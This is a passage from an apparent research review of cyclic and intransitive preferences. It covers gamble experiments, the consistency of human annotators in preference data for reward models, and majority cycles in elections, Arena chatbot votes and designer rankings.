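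The 51% estimate is the least reliable, because the model fit the other two sets well but not this one. The model also estimated that 37% of participants had the reverse cycle, although none of the 100 had repeated that cycle. After the ranking task, 33 people abandoned the common cycle and only 13 adopted it, which suggests that ranking the lotteries changed some people's preferences.

### Sixty repetitions of each choice

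A group estimate cannot show whether a few people always have cyclic preferences or many people sometimes do. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, to find out, Birnbaum (2021) took four of the sets that had produced the most cycles and presented each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 short sessions. He analysed 22 students after excluding two who appeared to answer at random.

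Seven of the 22 had significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time. Their patterns varied:

- One student had the cycle that Butler and Pogrebna's theory predicts in an estimated 95% of cases, across all four sets.
- Another repeated that cycle on 110 of 120 occasions in two sets, but almost always had a transitive ranking in the other two.
- A third began with mostly transitive choices, and after 21 sessions switched to the cycle in all four sets.
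- The remaining four had the reverse cycle in an estimated 8% to 33% of cases.

For 20 of the 22 students, the most common pattern was transitive. Across all students and sets, cycles made up about 14% of the estimated preferences. The third student's choices satisfied the triangle inequality in every set, so the older test would have missed the cycles.

The rates also differed greatly between experiments. The common cycle in the £27 set had an estimated share of 51% among the Warwick students but 2% in the new experiment. Some of the difference may be because one draw from an urn determined the prizes of both lotteries there, whereas Butler and Pogrebna used independent lotteries. But with a difference this large, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often people in general have cyclic preferences.

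### Using response times

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) uses response times to separate errors from preferences. People make easy choices faster and more accurately than hard ones, so when a person sometimes chooses A and sometimes B, the slower choices are more likely to be errors.

Their method requires that one option is never behind the other at any time limit. For example, if a person chooses A 12 times and B eight times, A must also have been chosen at least as often as B among the choices made within one second, within two seconds, and so on. In their model, the strength of a person's preference varies around an average, and stronger preferences produce faster choices. If A is never behind, then preferences above any given strength favour A at least as often as B. The average must then favour A or be zero, whatever the pattern of errors.

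They applied the method to two existing experiments with gambles, one with 60 participants and the other with 30. Both had recorded response times and repeated each choice at least 12 times. In the larger experiment, they could establish every preference in 21% of the possible loops of gambles, and 19% of those loops were true cycles. In the smaller one, they could do so for 54% of loops, and 14% of those were true cycles. These percentages are shares of loops, averaged over participants, not shares of people with intransitive preferences.

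Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider this conclusive evidence that intransitive preferences exist, but it depends on the assumption that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. Suppose the advisor in Regenwetter and colleagues' example took equally long over every choice. For each pair, the option she chose more often would be ahead at every time limit, so the method would report a cycle even though she followed a transitive ranking every day. The model excludes this case because it assumes that strengths add up. If she prefers A to B and B to C, her preference for A over C must be stronger than either of those preferences, so she should choose between A and C faster.

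In the cycles they found, people usually gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, did so repeatedly, and then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize. The 2024 version of the paper distinguishes this from near-indifference, in which people find close options hard to tell apart. Tversky's participants instead took more money in the small steps and a better chance in the large one. Birnbaum (2010) also found that few people's choices fit any version of Tversky's threshold rule. The evidence that some people's preferences cycle is therefore stronger than the evidence for Tversky's explanation.

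### How far gambles bear on texts

The experiments support the claim that a minority of people have intransitive preferences between some gambles. They do not show how common such preferences are in ordinary choices, because the researchers chose gambles that were likely to produce cycles. In these gambles, a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize, or a higher average payout came with more risk, so no option was clearly best. Tversky's results show that modest changes to the spacing between gambles can halve the number of people who choose in cycles.

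Choices between texts share some of these features. Two answers from the same language model are often close in quality, and each may be better on a different criterion. An annotator could therefore switch criteria from one pair to the next, much as Tversky's employer does.

A gamble has a few attributes that the experimenter can set exactly, while a text has many that different readers may notice or weigh differently. Tversky displayed his gambles in a fixed format because people who saw different attributes would not produce the cycles he predicted. Nobody chooses the answers in a preference dataset to produce cycles, so cycles caused by ignoring small differences may be rarer there. They could also be more common, since a reader has more attributes to switch between. Experiments with gambles cannot show which is true.

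Forced-choice questions can also make preferences look intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that people who must choose between two options they like equally will choose each about half the time, which easily produces apparent cycles in small samples. The same problem arises when annotators cannot declare a tie.

Asking each question twice would be easier to apply to texts than timing the choices, because response times would depend heavily on how long each answer takes to read.

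## How consistent individual annotators are

The gamble experiments could detect cycles because each participant compared every pair of options, usually more than once. Preference datasets for language models almost never include such comparisons, so most of the evidence about annotators concerns other inconsistencies, such as choosing differently when the same question is repeated.

### What preference datasets can reveal

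A dataset can show a cycle in one person's preferences only if that person compares every pair among at least three answers to the same prompt. HelpSteer3-Preference has only two answers per prompt, and InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers in a list instead of comparing each pair.

Comparisons derived from a ranking can look as if annotators made them independently. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts to read three AI-written research reports on the same question and award gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. They then converted each set of medals into three pairwise comparisons, which can never conflict because they come from one ordering.

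On Arena, a visitor votes between two models' answers to one prompt, and the next visitor usually enters a different one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* contains 128,287 such votes on 53 models. Its prompts almost never recur across pairs of models, so in practice cycles can show up only in the models' overall win rates.

Some human datasets contain no direct comparisons. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, SHP-2, takes its labels from forums such as Reddit. According to *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), comment A counts as preferred to comment B if A appeared later and still has a higher vote score. SHP-2 has about 4.8 million responses to 900,000 prompts, so it has plenty of triples, but none can form a cycle. If A is later and higher-scoring than B, and B is later and higher-scoring than C, then A must also be later and higher-scoring than C.

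Reducing annotation work can also remove cycles from the data. Amidei suggests software that records A as preferred to C, without asking, once an annotator has chosen A over B and B over C. This saves a lot of work when there are many answers, but it assumes that preferences are transitive, which is what a study of cycles would test.

To test whether individual annotators have truly cyclic preferences, researchers would need one person to judge all pairs among at least three answers, in random order, and then to judge them again. Repeating the comparisons reduces the total number needed. If annotators err on 10% of comparisons and have truly cyclic preferences on 5% of triples, cycles would appear in 12.2% of triples, compared with 9% if all preferences were transitive. Without repeats, a study would need about 700 triples, or 2,100 comparisons, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference,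 and the researchers would have to know the error rate already. If annotators answered everything twice, the same cycle would appear both times in 3.3% of triples, compared with 0.7% if all preferences were transitive. About 200 triples, or 1,200 comparisons, would then be enough, and the repeated answers would also supply the error rate. This would be a small project compared with InstructGPT, for which OpenAI collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts.

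There seems to be no published study that counts cycles in each annotator's choices between chatbot answers. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions, but tested only language-model judges for cycles. Checking individual people's choices for cycles is common in other fields. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where readers prefer labels on maps, counts the cycles in each participant's choices and compares them with the number expected from random choices.

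### Transitivity in judgments of search results

The nearest direct measurement comes from research on search engines. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2021) paid crowd workers to judge which of two web pages was more relevant to a search query. They used 12 queries, each with 12 pages split evenly among three relevance grades that professional judges had assigned. Workers compared all 66 pairs of pages for each query, which gives 220 triples per query. At least three workers judged each pair, and the researchers took a majority vote, giving more weight to workers who did better on test questions.

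When workers had to choose one page, 96% of triples were transitive on average, ranging from 91% to 100% across queries. When workers could also call the pages equivalent, the average fell to 75%.

Random error alone could explain the 4% of triples that formed cycles, without any intransitive preferences. It produces cycles at a rate of e(1 − e), where e is the error rate of the majority answer, and this is 4% when e is 4.2%. If three workers err independently, each can be wrong about 12% of the time while the majority is wrong only 4.2% of the time.

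The workers' disagreements suggest that they erred at least this often. Their agreement score (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.498) means that two workers gave the same answer about 75% of the time. If they disagreed only because of independent errors, each was wrong about 15% of the time, which would produce cycles in about 5.5% of triples, slightly more than Hui and Berberich found. The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard to judge, which is unlikely, but the data shows no extra cycles that intransitive preferences would be needed to explain.

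The 96% figure also describes a crowd rather than any one person. Each worker made 55 forced choices on average, and Hui and Berberich had too few triples from any one worker to analyse. They cite an earlier test by Carterette and colleagues, in which six trained judges each compared all the pairs for a query. On average, 99% of triples were transitive, and no judge fell below 98%, which an error rate of 1% would account for.

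In the version with ties, about 44 of the roughly 56 intransitive triples per query contained exactly two ties rather than a cycle: A is equivalent to B and B to C, but A is better than C. A worker with perfectly transitive preferences can answer this way. For example, if three pages deserve scores of 2.0, 1.4 and 0.8, and the worker reports a difference only when the gap is at least 1, the second page ties with both others but the first beats the third. Among triples with no ties, 98% were transitive.

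Amidei, commenting on a 2017 version of the study, offers another reason for the gap between 96% transitivity without ties and 75% with them. Random answers are transitive 75% of the time without ties but only 48% of the time with them. This explains only part of the gap. After Amidei's correction for chance, which gives random answers a score of 0 and perfectly transitive answers a score of 1, the forced choices score 0.84 and the choices with ties allowed score 0.52.

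For chatbot answers, 96% is probably too high. Workers judged only relevance, and many of the pages differed clearly in grade. Annotators comparing chatbot answers usually judge overall quality, so they have more criteria to switch between, and the answers are often closer in quality.

### How often annotators repeat a choice

Researchers can estimate how many cycles to expect by chance from how often annotators change their answers, without collecting any triples. In the true-and-error model, if each answer has probability e of being an error, a person asked the same question twice gives different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). Errors produce a cycle in a transitive triple with probability e(1 − e), which is half the probability of changing an answer. If annotators change 20% of their answers when asked again, about 10% of triples should be cyclic even if every preference is transitive.

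In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called their preferred answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

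If annotators change 32% of their choices when they repeat a comparison, their error rate is 20%, and random errors alone would produce cycles in 16% of triples. A dataset with that many cycles would therefore not be evidence of intransitive preferences. This rate is four times the one Hui and Berberich measured.

The estimate is rough because it rests on 75 comparisons. Sampling error alone means the true repeat rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, so the rate of cycles expected by chance could be between 11% and 21%. Participants could also choose "about the same", and a switch to that option presumably counted as a change, so outright reversals may have been rarer than the repeat rate suggests. But the researchers had selected pairs of answers that differed substantially, and people may be less consistent when two answers are nearly alike.

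With an error rate of 20%, even a program that knew these participants' underlying preferences perfectly would match only 80% of their recorded choices. The researchers therefore kept only the clear preferences, which left 291 pairs from 821 usable judgments. These labels are more reliable, but they exclude the pairs on which people were unsure.

Amidei recommends checking annotators with triples instead of repeats, because a retest costs extra and annotators may become careless or tired. But triples alone don't give a separate estimate of the error rate.

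### How often annotators agree with each other

Annotators agree with one another about as often as the retested participants agreed with themselves. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and people hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and chose opposite answers on 4.5%. On the rest, one group called a tie and the other did not.

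A 70% agreement rate does not by itself show that people want different things. Two annotators with identical preferences who each err independently on 20% of comparisons will agree 68% of the time. Only repeated judgments by the same annotator can show how much of the disagreement is error.

Agreement also depends on which answers people compare. Hwang and colleagues had two experts judge each set of three reports, and the experts gave the same verdict on 55% of pairs. They spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set, so haste probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Other evaluations of long AI-written reports found 68% to 84% agreement, but they compared only three or four systems. Hwang and colleagues compared six, several of similar quality, and agreement rose substantially when they limited the analysis to one strong, one middling and one weak system.

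Measured agreement also depends on how ties are counted. Hwang and colleagues report that it rises from 55% to 82.9% if a pair earns half credit when only one expert called it a tie. That number is hard to accept as it stands, because even half credit for every disagreement would raise 55% to only 77.5%.

There is some evidence that the experts had different standards. Hwang and colleagues asked them to rank the reports overall and to rate separate qualities of each one. One expert's rankings mostly followed that expert's ratings for relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. More careful judging would not remove this kind of disagreement. But each expert made only 15 to 30 comparisons, so some of the apparent differences could be due to chance.

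Developers often raise agreement by choosing annotators who already agree with them. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), when screening contractors for InstructGPT, OpenAI tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, and it also compared candidates' rankings with the researchers' own. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Agreement among annotators who passed such a test is weak evidence of how much people in general agree.

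### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Annotators may also give an answer when they have no preference. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes, a term from 1960s research on people whose answers to the same survey question varied almost at random between interviews. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of the human feedback used to train language models may consist of non-attitudes, and that developers should check for them before deciding how to combine people's answers.

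They tested the idea on two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

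Both figures include differences that are not contradictions. Of the 136 PRISM pairs counted as inconsistent, only 65 involved a person rating the same answer twice. In the other 71, the answers differed, and a person can reasonably score two different answers to the same prompt differently. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent.

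The 36% inconsistency rate in PluriHarms comes from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. In the other four, they judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other, so a consistent person should rate them differently. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers considered correct. Without those, the inconsistency rate is about 20%.

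The strongest evidence comes from the equivalent prompts, where 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but gave a 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. People were more consistent on an innocuous pair of prompts about Goldman Sachs executives, where 5% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

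The researchers examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone rated the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences people made up on the spot, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Of the other five, four appeared to be misreadings and one an unsettled opinion. The classification depended largely on the topic. For example, the researchers counted changed ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a real preference about greetings. They note that they looked only at inconsistent cases, so the 44 cases do not show how common non-attitudes are.

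#### Effects on majority labels

Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out inconsistent annotators shifts the average harm rating by more than 13 points and reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Both results use a different measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, the researchers then divided how much the ratings varied within a theme by how much they varied in random sets of prompts that the same person had rated.

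The half of the annotators with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Leaving out the less consistent half would therefore move the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

The 18.6% figure comes from a simulation in which groups of five annotators voted on whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with votes drawn from all annotators, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The figure may be the total of these 28 changes as a share of about 150 prompts. If so, leaving out the less consistent half changed the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

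The measure is also flawed because prompts in the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates a mild prompt about animal cruelty at 30 and a graphic one at 90 has a higher ratio than someone who rates both at 100, but the first person may just be drawing finer distinctions. This could be why people with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings on average. The result shows that majority verdicts from five people depend on who the five are, but it is weak evidence that inconsistency is the cause.

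#### Objections and remedies

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that existing statistical methods for noisy annotators, such as those that estimate each person's error rate, don't solve the problem. These methods treat every answer as a noisy sign of some preference, but a non-attitude carries no information about preferences. The researchers also argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and topic of the prompt. They accept that nobody yet knows how common the problem is, or whether removing inconsistent ratings produces better reward models.

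Ratings may also exaggerate how inconsistent people are when they compare answers. A person who scores more generously on Tuesday than on Monday will give both answers in a pair higher scores, but may still prefer the same one. The PRISM and PluriHarms results therefore can't be converted directly into an error rate for comparisons.

As a remedy, they propose that developers show each annotator 5% to 8% of the items a second time, at least 20 items after the first showing. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank annotators. If a person's true repeat rate is 68%, the rate measured from 20 repeats could easily be between 48% and 88%.

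Repeating a question to the same annotator doesn't show whether different annotators interpret it the same way. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may answer consistently while judging different things.

### When annotators miss a difference

An annotator may have a clear and stable preference but fail to notice the difference that matters. One answer might contain a subtle factual error that takes ten minutes to check. Xing models this by supposing that the difference between two answers affects the annotator's choice only as far as the annotator attends to it:

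log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (R(A) − R(B))

R is the score the annotator would give each answer after careful thought. The attention multiplier β is high when the difference between the two answers is easy to see and close to zero when it is hidden. The default η covers tendencies unrelated to quality, such as favouring the first answer. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which η is 0 and β is the same for every pair.

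When β varies between pairs, fitted scores can rank answers wrongly even if the majority is right about every pair. In the earlier example from Xing's model, the true scores are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, with no default, but the fitted scores put B above A.

| Pair | True difference | Attention (β) | Chance of choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
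| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% |

Annotators give ten times as much attention to the difference between B and C as to the difference between A and C. B therefore beats C far more often than A does, so B gets the highest fitted score even though A is the better answer.

Counting majorities would give the right order here, since A beats both of the others. It always does in Xing's model without defaults, because β is never negative and low attention only moves choice probabilities toward 50%. Limited attention alone therefore cannot make C usually beat A. A stable cycle requires defaults that differ between pairs, or preferences that are truly intransitive.

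Limited attention can still produce many accidental cycles. An annotator with the probabilities in the table who judges each pair once will produce a cycle 24% of the time, almost as often as someone who guesses. If asked everything twice, the same annotator would change 39% of their answers. The rule that chance cycles occur half as often as reversals would predict cycles only 20% of the time, which is too low because the rule assumes that every pair is equally hard. A dataset can contain somewhat more cycles than the rule predicts without anyone having intransitive preferences, so a researcher needs a separate error rate for each pair.

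Labels alone cannot show why a choice is close. If annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, the answers may be nearly equal and easy to compare, or very different and hard to compare. Xing proves that, without assumptions about attention and defaults, the same choice probabilities fit any set of true scores. Collecting more labels of the same kind or training a larger reward model does not solve this problem.

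Even if β is known, low attention makes labels much less informative. An annotator whose β is a tenth as large must judge about a hundred times as many comparisons to provide the same information. By Xing's lower bound, identifying the better of two answers with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 20 labels when the better answer wins 60% of the time, and more than 2,000 when it wins 51% of the time. Doubling annotators' attention has about the same effect as collecting four times as many labels, which favours giving people more time or help on fewer comparisons.

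Xing's evidence that attention varies between people comes from an experiment on perception. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive participant responded to the same difference in angle six times as strongly as the least sensitive. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave information about the size of the difference that single choices did not. Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step in quality. It is unclear whether looking longer influenced the choice, since people may look longer at what they are about to choose. The task also has a correct answer that people can see at a glance, so the experiment doesn't show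 how much attention varies when annotators compare long texts.

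## Majority cycles in theory and in real votes

Even if every annotator ranked answers consistently, the group could still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Liu and colleagues argue that such majority cycles are so common that no reward model can fully represent a group's preferences. Their proofs are sound, but the conclusion depends on how people's rankings are distributed. Votes in elections, on chatbots and on graphic designs give some evidence about that distribution.

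### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. Each annotator ranks all the answers to a prompt in a strict order, so no individual has cyclic preferences.
2. A reward model represents the group if, whenever a majority prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher score. The scores do not have to predict the size of the majority.
3. Such scores exist exactly when there are no majority cycles.
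4. If annotators' rankings follow the Luce model, a way of generating random rankings, the chance of at least one majority cycle approaches 100% as the number of answers grows.

It follows that, with enough answers, no reward model can represent the group.

Premises 1 and 2 favour reward models, because annotators with cyclic preferences of their own would make the problem worse, and a stricter definition of representing a group would be harder to meet. Premise 3 is a theorem that holds whenever no pair is exactly tied.

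Only Premise 4 is open to dispute. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020), a paper on voting theory, states that any pattern of winning margins can come from some group of voters with ordinary rankings, as long as the margins are all odd or all even. Majorities can therefore form cycles even when each voter is consistent, and how often this happens depends on which rankings people hold.

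### Cycles among random rankings

The simplest assumption is impartial culture, under which each annotator independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Three answers have six possible rankings, so three annotators can rank them in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. A majority cycle appears only if the annotators' three rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, or ACB, CBA and BAC. Three annotators can hold each set of rankings in six different orders, so 12 of the 216 combinations contain a cycle. The chance of a cycle is therefore 1 in 18, or about 5.6%.

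With a very large number of annotators, the chance of a cycle among three answers rises to 8.8%. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that the chance rises to 25% when every head-to-head contest is almost tied, because the three majorities then behave like three separate coin flips.

Liu and colleagues also tried assuming, for three answers, that every possible division of a population among the six rankings is equally likely. About 6% of the divisions they simulated produced a cycle. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) derives the exact figure, 1 in 16.

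Under impartial culture, cycles become almost certain as answers are added. If three annotators rank 300 answers, the answers can be split into 100 separate groups of three. The rankings within each group are independent of those in the others, so each group has its own 1 in 18 chance of a cycle. The chance that no group has a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or 0.3%. With 30 answers, the same reasoning gives a 43% chance of a cycle. The true chance of a cycle is higher in both cases, because this calculation ignores cycles between groups.

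The Luce model relaxes impartial culture by allowing some answers to be better than others. It gives each answer a positive weight, and the chance that an annotator puts an answer first is its weight divided by the total weight of all the answers. The annotator then chooses second place from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on down the ranking. If A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the chance of the ranking ABC is 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%. Three annotators then produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, less than half as often as under impartial culture. In 100 separate groups of three such answers, the chance of at least one cycle is still 92%.

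Liu and colleagues prove the general result for any panel of at least three annotators, if all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits. The chance of no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows, at a rate that may depend on the panel's size and the limits.

### Cycles in a panel and cycles in a population

The conclusion is weaker because, under the Luce model, the chance that an annotator ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of A's and B's weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of each weight as the score. In the example, A beats B 67% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time, exactly as Bradley-Terry requires. If rankings follow the Luce model, a reward model with the right scores reproduces the population's preferences on every pair, and the population has no majority cycle.

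The theorem produces cycles because the panel stays a fixed size, possibly as small as three, while the number of answers grows. These cycles depend on which annotators happen to be on the panel. With 101 annotators instead of three, the chance of a cycle among the answers weighted 4, 2 and 1 falls from 2.5% to less than 0.1%. A large set of answers would still contain some cycles, but mainly among answers with nearly equal weights, whose order matters little.

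Whether this matters depends on whose preferences the reward model is meant to represent. If it is meant to represent only the panel, the theorem applies as stated. If the annotators stand in for a wider population of users, as they usually do in chatbot training, fitting the panel's cycles would mean fitting noise. Liu and colleagues keep the panel fixed and leave open what happens when the panel and the number of answers grow together. They also acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few answers. A language model can write an almost unlimited number of answers to a prompt, so large numbers are relevant, but they do not create cycles in a population that follows the Luce model.

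A group can still have a favourite answer when its majority preferences contain a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the first three of four answers form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, but the fourth beats all three. A reward model can score the fourth answer highest, and training a language model to maximise that score would then push it toward that answer.

They prove that such an overall winner also becomes rare as answers are added. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers, and it falls faster with larger panels. Their simulations used three to six annotators and 100 to 400 answers, one of which could have up to 1.65 times the weight of each of the others. In the whole population, an answer with that advantage would be preferred to each rival 62% of the time, making it the clear winner. In a small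 panel, it seldom beats every rival, because it faces hundreds of them with only a few votes in each comparison.

The theorem therefore shows that small panels produce cycles when people's rankings are random enough, but not that populations do. A population can have cycles only if its rankings are distributed differently, as in the example of three voters with rotated rankings. Whether real populations have such distributions is an empirical question.

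### Elections and polls

Elections are the best-studied case of majority cycles. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries. An average of about 1,730 people per election rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, with ties allowed, and worked out who would have won each head-to-head contest.

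None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without an overall winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but weighting the survey to correct for under-represented groups of voters removed that cycle. The study also looked for cycles among options that had lost to the winner. Of 8,099 sets of three options, five (0.06%) formed a cycle. Impartial culture would predict about 700.

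The surveys also contradict impartial culture directly. Under that assumption, a voter is equally likely to rank a party or candidate in any place. Barbaro and Kurella rejected this for 1,422 of 1,429 parties and candidates.

They attribute the lack of cycles to ideology. Voters tend to prefer parties close to their own position on a left-right scale, so few rank a centre party last. The 2017 Dutch election shows how this makes cycles less likely even when contests are close. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 led the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD led the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both narrow results would have created a cycle, but only 50 respondents ranked GroenLinks first, VVD second and D66 last, the only order that supports both reversals. Other voters who supported one reversal usually opposed the other.

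Majority cycles can be rare even when voters do not share a single scale. Barbaro and Kurella found that one dimension was rarely enough to describe people's ratings and that about half of the elections needed three, yet cycles were almost absent.

Barbaro and Kurella's review of earlier research identifies two exceptions, the national elections in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016, which probably had a cycle. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kurrild-Klitgaard, the political scientist who reported the Danish case, as evidence of cycles in real data.

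Actual ballots give similar results for public elections but not for small polls. According to *BallotRank* (2026), 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections had an option that beat every other option. Only 74% of 22,309 polls on a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote had one.

The remaining 26% of polls did not all have cycles. Ties, which are common when few people vote, can also prevent any option from beating all the others. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates the two cases in a large collection of rankings. In 86% of its elections, one option beat all the others. In another 8%, an option was unbeaten but tied with at least one rival. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to at least one other, which is possible only if there is a cycle. That share was 35% for rankings of cities. The collection also includes results from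 the Tour de France, which do not reflect people's preferences.

Majority cycles are almost absent among large electorates choosing between a few well-known options, but can be common in other settings. Many preference datasets have only one annotator per prompt, so they contain no majorities. When several people judge the same answers, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, which has three to five annotators per pair, the majorities are more like those of a small poll than those of a large electorate. Chatbot answers also have no established left-right order for annotators to follow.

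### Votes on chatbots

Xing's analysis of Arena tests whether a single score per language model can reproduce the win rates, which is a stricter requirement than having no majority cycles. The cyclic share described earlier was 4.2% in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise. If a single score per model had generated the votes, a share this high would have appeared less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

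The misfit is small. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, where the result of a fair coin flip carries one bit. Part of this loss is noise, and about 0.0013 bits remain after Xing's rough correction. For two evenly matched models, this remaining loss is equivalent to predicting a win rate about two percentage points away from the true one.

Xing found no individual cycle that stood out. The strongest three-model cycle was about three standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable when there are many cycles to check. The evidence for cycles comes from a slight excess across the whole set of votes.

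The result holds when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 or 200 instead of 100, although the evidence is weaker at 50 (p = 0.046). It also depends on how ties are treated. Xing left out ties, which made up 31% of the original 57,477 votes. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides raises the p-value to 0.06. When Xing also included pairs with few votes, the excess was no longer significant. The platform chose which pairs of models to show, so the result applies only to those pairs.

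The most important caveat is that the votes pool many people and prompts, which can create a cyclic share even when, on each prompt, one score per model explains the votes. Suppose half of all prompts are about coding, where model A scores two points above B and B scores two points above C, and the three models are equally good on the other half. On coding prompts, Bradley-Terry gives A an 88% chance of beating B, B an 88% chance of beating C, and A a 98% chance of beating C. On the others, each chance is 50%. Over all prompts, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that fit the first two figures would put the third at 83%.

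The cyclic share in this example is 4.3%, even though there is no sampling noise and no cyclic preferences. The excess that Xing found could therefore come entirely from differences between prompts or between voters. Xing suggests limited attention as another possible cause and acknowledges that the votes can't be used to tell these causes apart. A reward model scores each answer to each prompt separately, so a misfit caused by pooling prompts would not affect it.

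### Professional designers

A better test of cycles within a prompt needs several people to judge the same set of answers. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) collected such data for graphic design in *TASTE*. They gave each prompt to four image generators and had five professional designers compare every pair of the resulting images. The comparisons covered nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, each with its own 80 prompts. One group of five designers judged five of the criteria and a different group judged the other four.

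Zhu and colleagues converted each designer's six choices into a ranking, took the majority of the five designers on each pair, and checked whether the majorities contained a cycle. If five people ranked four images at random, their majorities would contain a cycle on 21.1% of prompts. That rate is much lower than the 62.5% for a single judge who guesses on every pair, because each random ranking is free of cycles.

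To compare designers with other groups, Zhu and colleagues drew samples of the same size, five people and four items, from three existing datasets. Sushi contains about 5,000 people's rankings of types of sushi, MovieLens has ratings of films, and HPSv2 has rankings of AI-generated images, mostly photographic in style. The table also gives the average Kendall's τ between pairs of people, which is 1 if their rankings are identical, 0 on average if they rank at random, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

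| Data | Prompts or samples with a majority cycle | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| *Designers judging style* | | |
| Overall preference | 15.0% | 0.16 |
| Mood and tone | 12.5% | 0.15 |
| Visual hierarchy | 8.7% | 0.13 |
| Colour harmony | 13.8% | 0.10 |
| Typography | 7.5% | 0.12 |
| *Designers judging fit to the description* | | |
| Overall preference | 15.0% | 0.16 |
| Colour accuracy | 11.3% | 0.14 |
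| Spatial accuracy | 15.0% | 0.18 |
| Typography | 6.2% | 0.22 |
| *Other datasets* | | |
| Sushi | 10.7% | 0.14 |
| MovieLens | 14.6% | 0.22 |
| HPSv2 | 6.0% | 0.30 |
| *Random rankings* | 21.1% | 0 |

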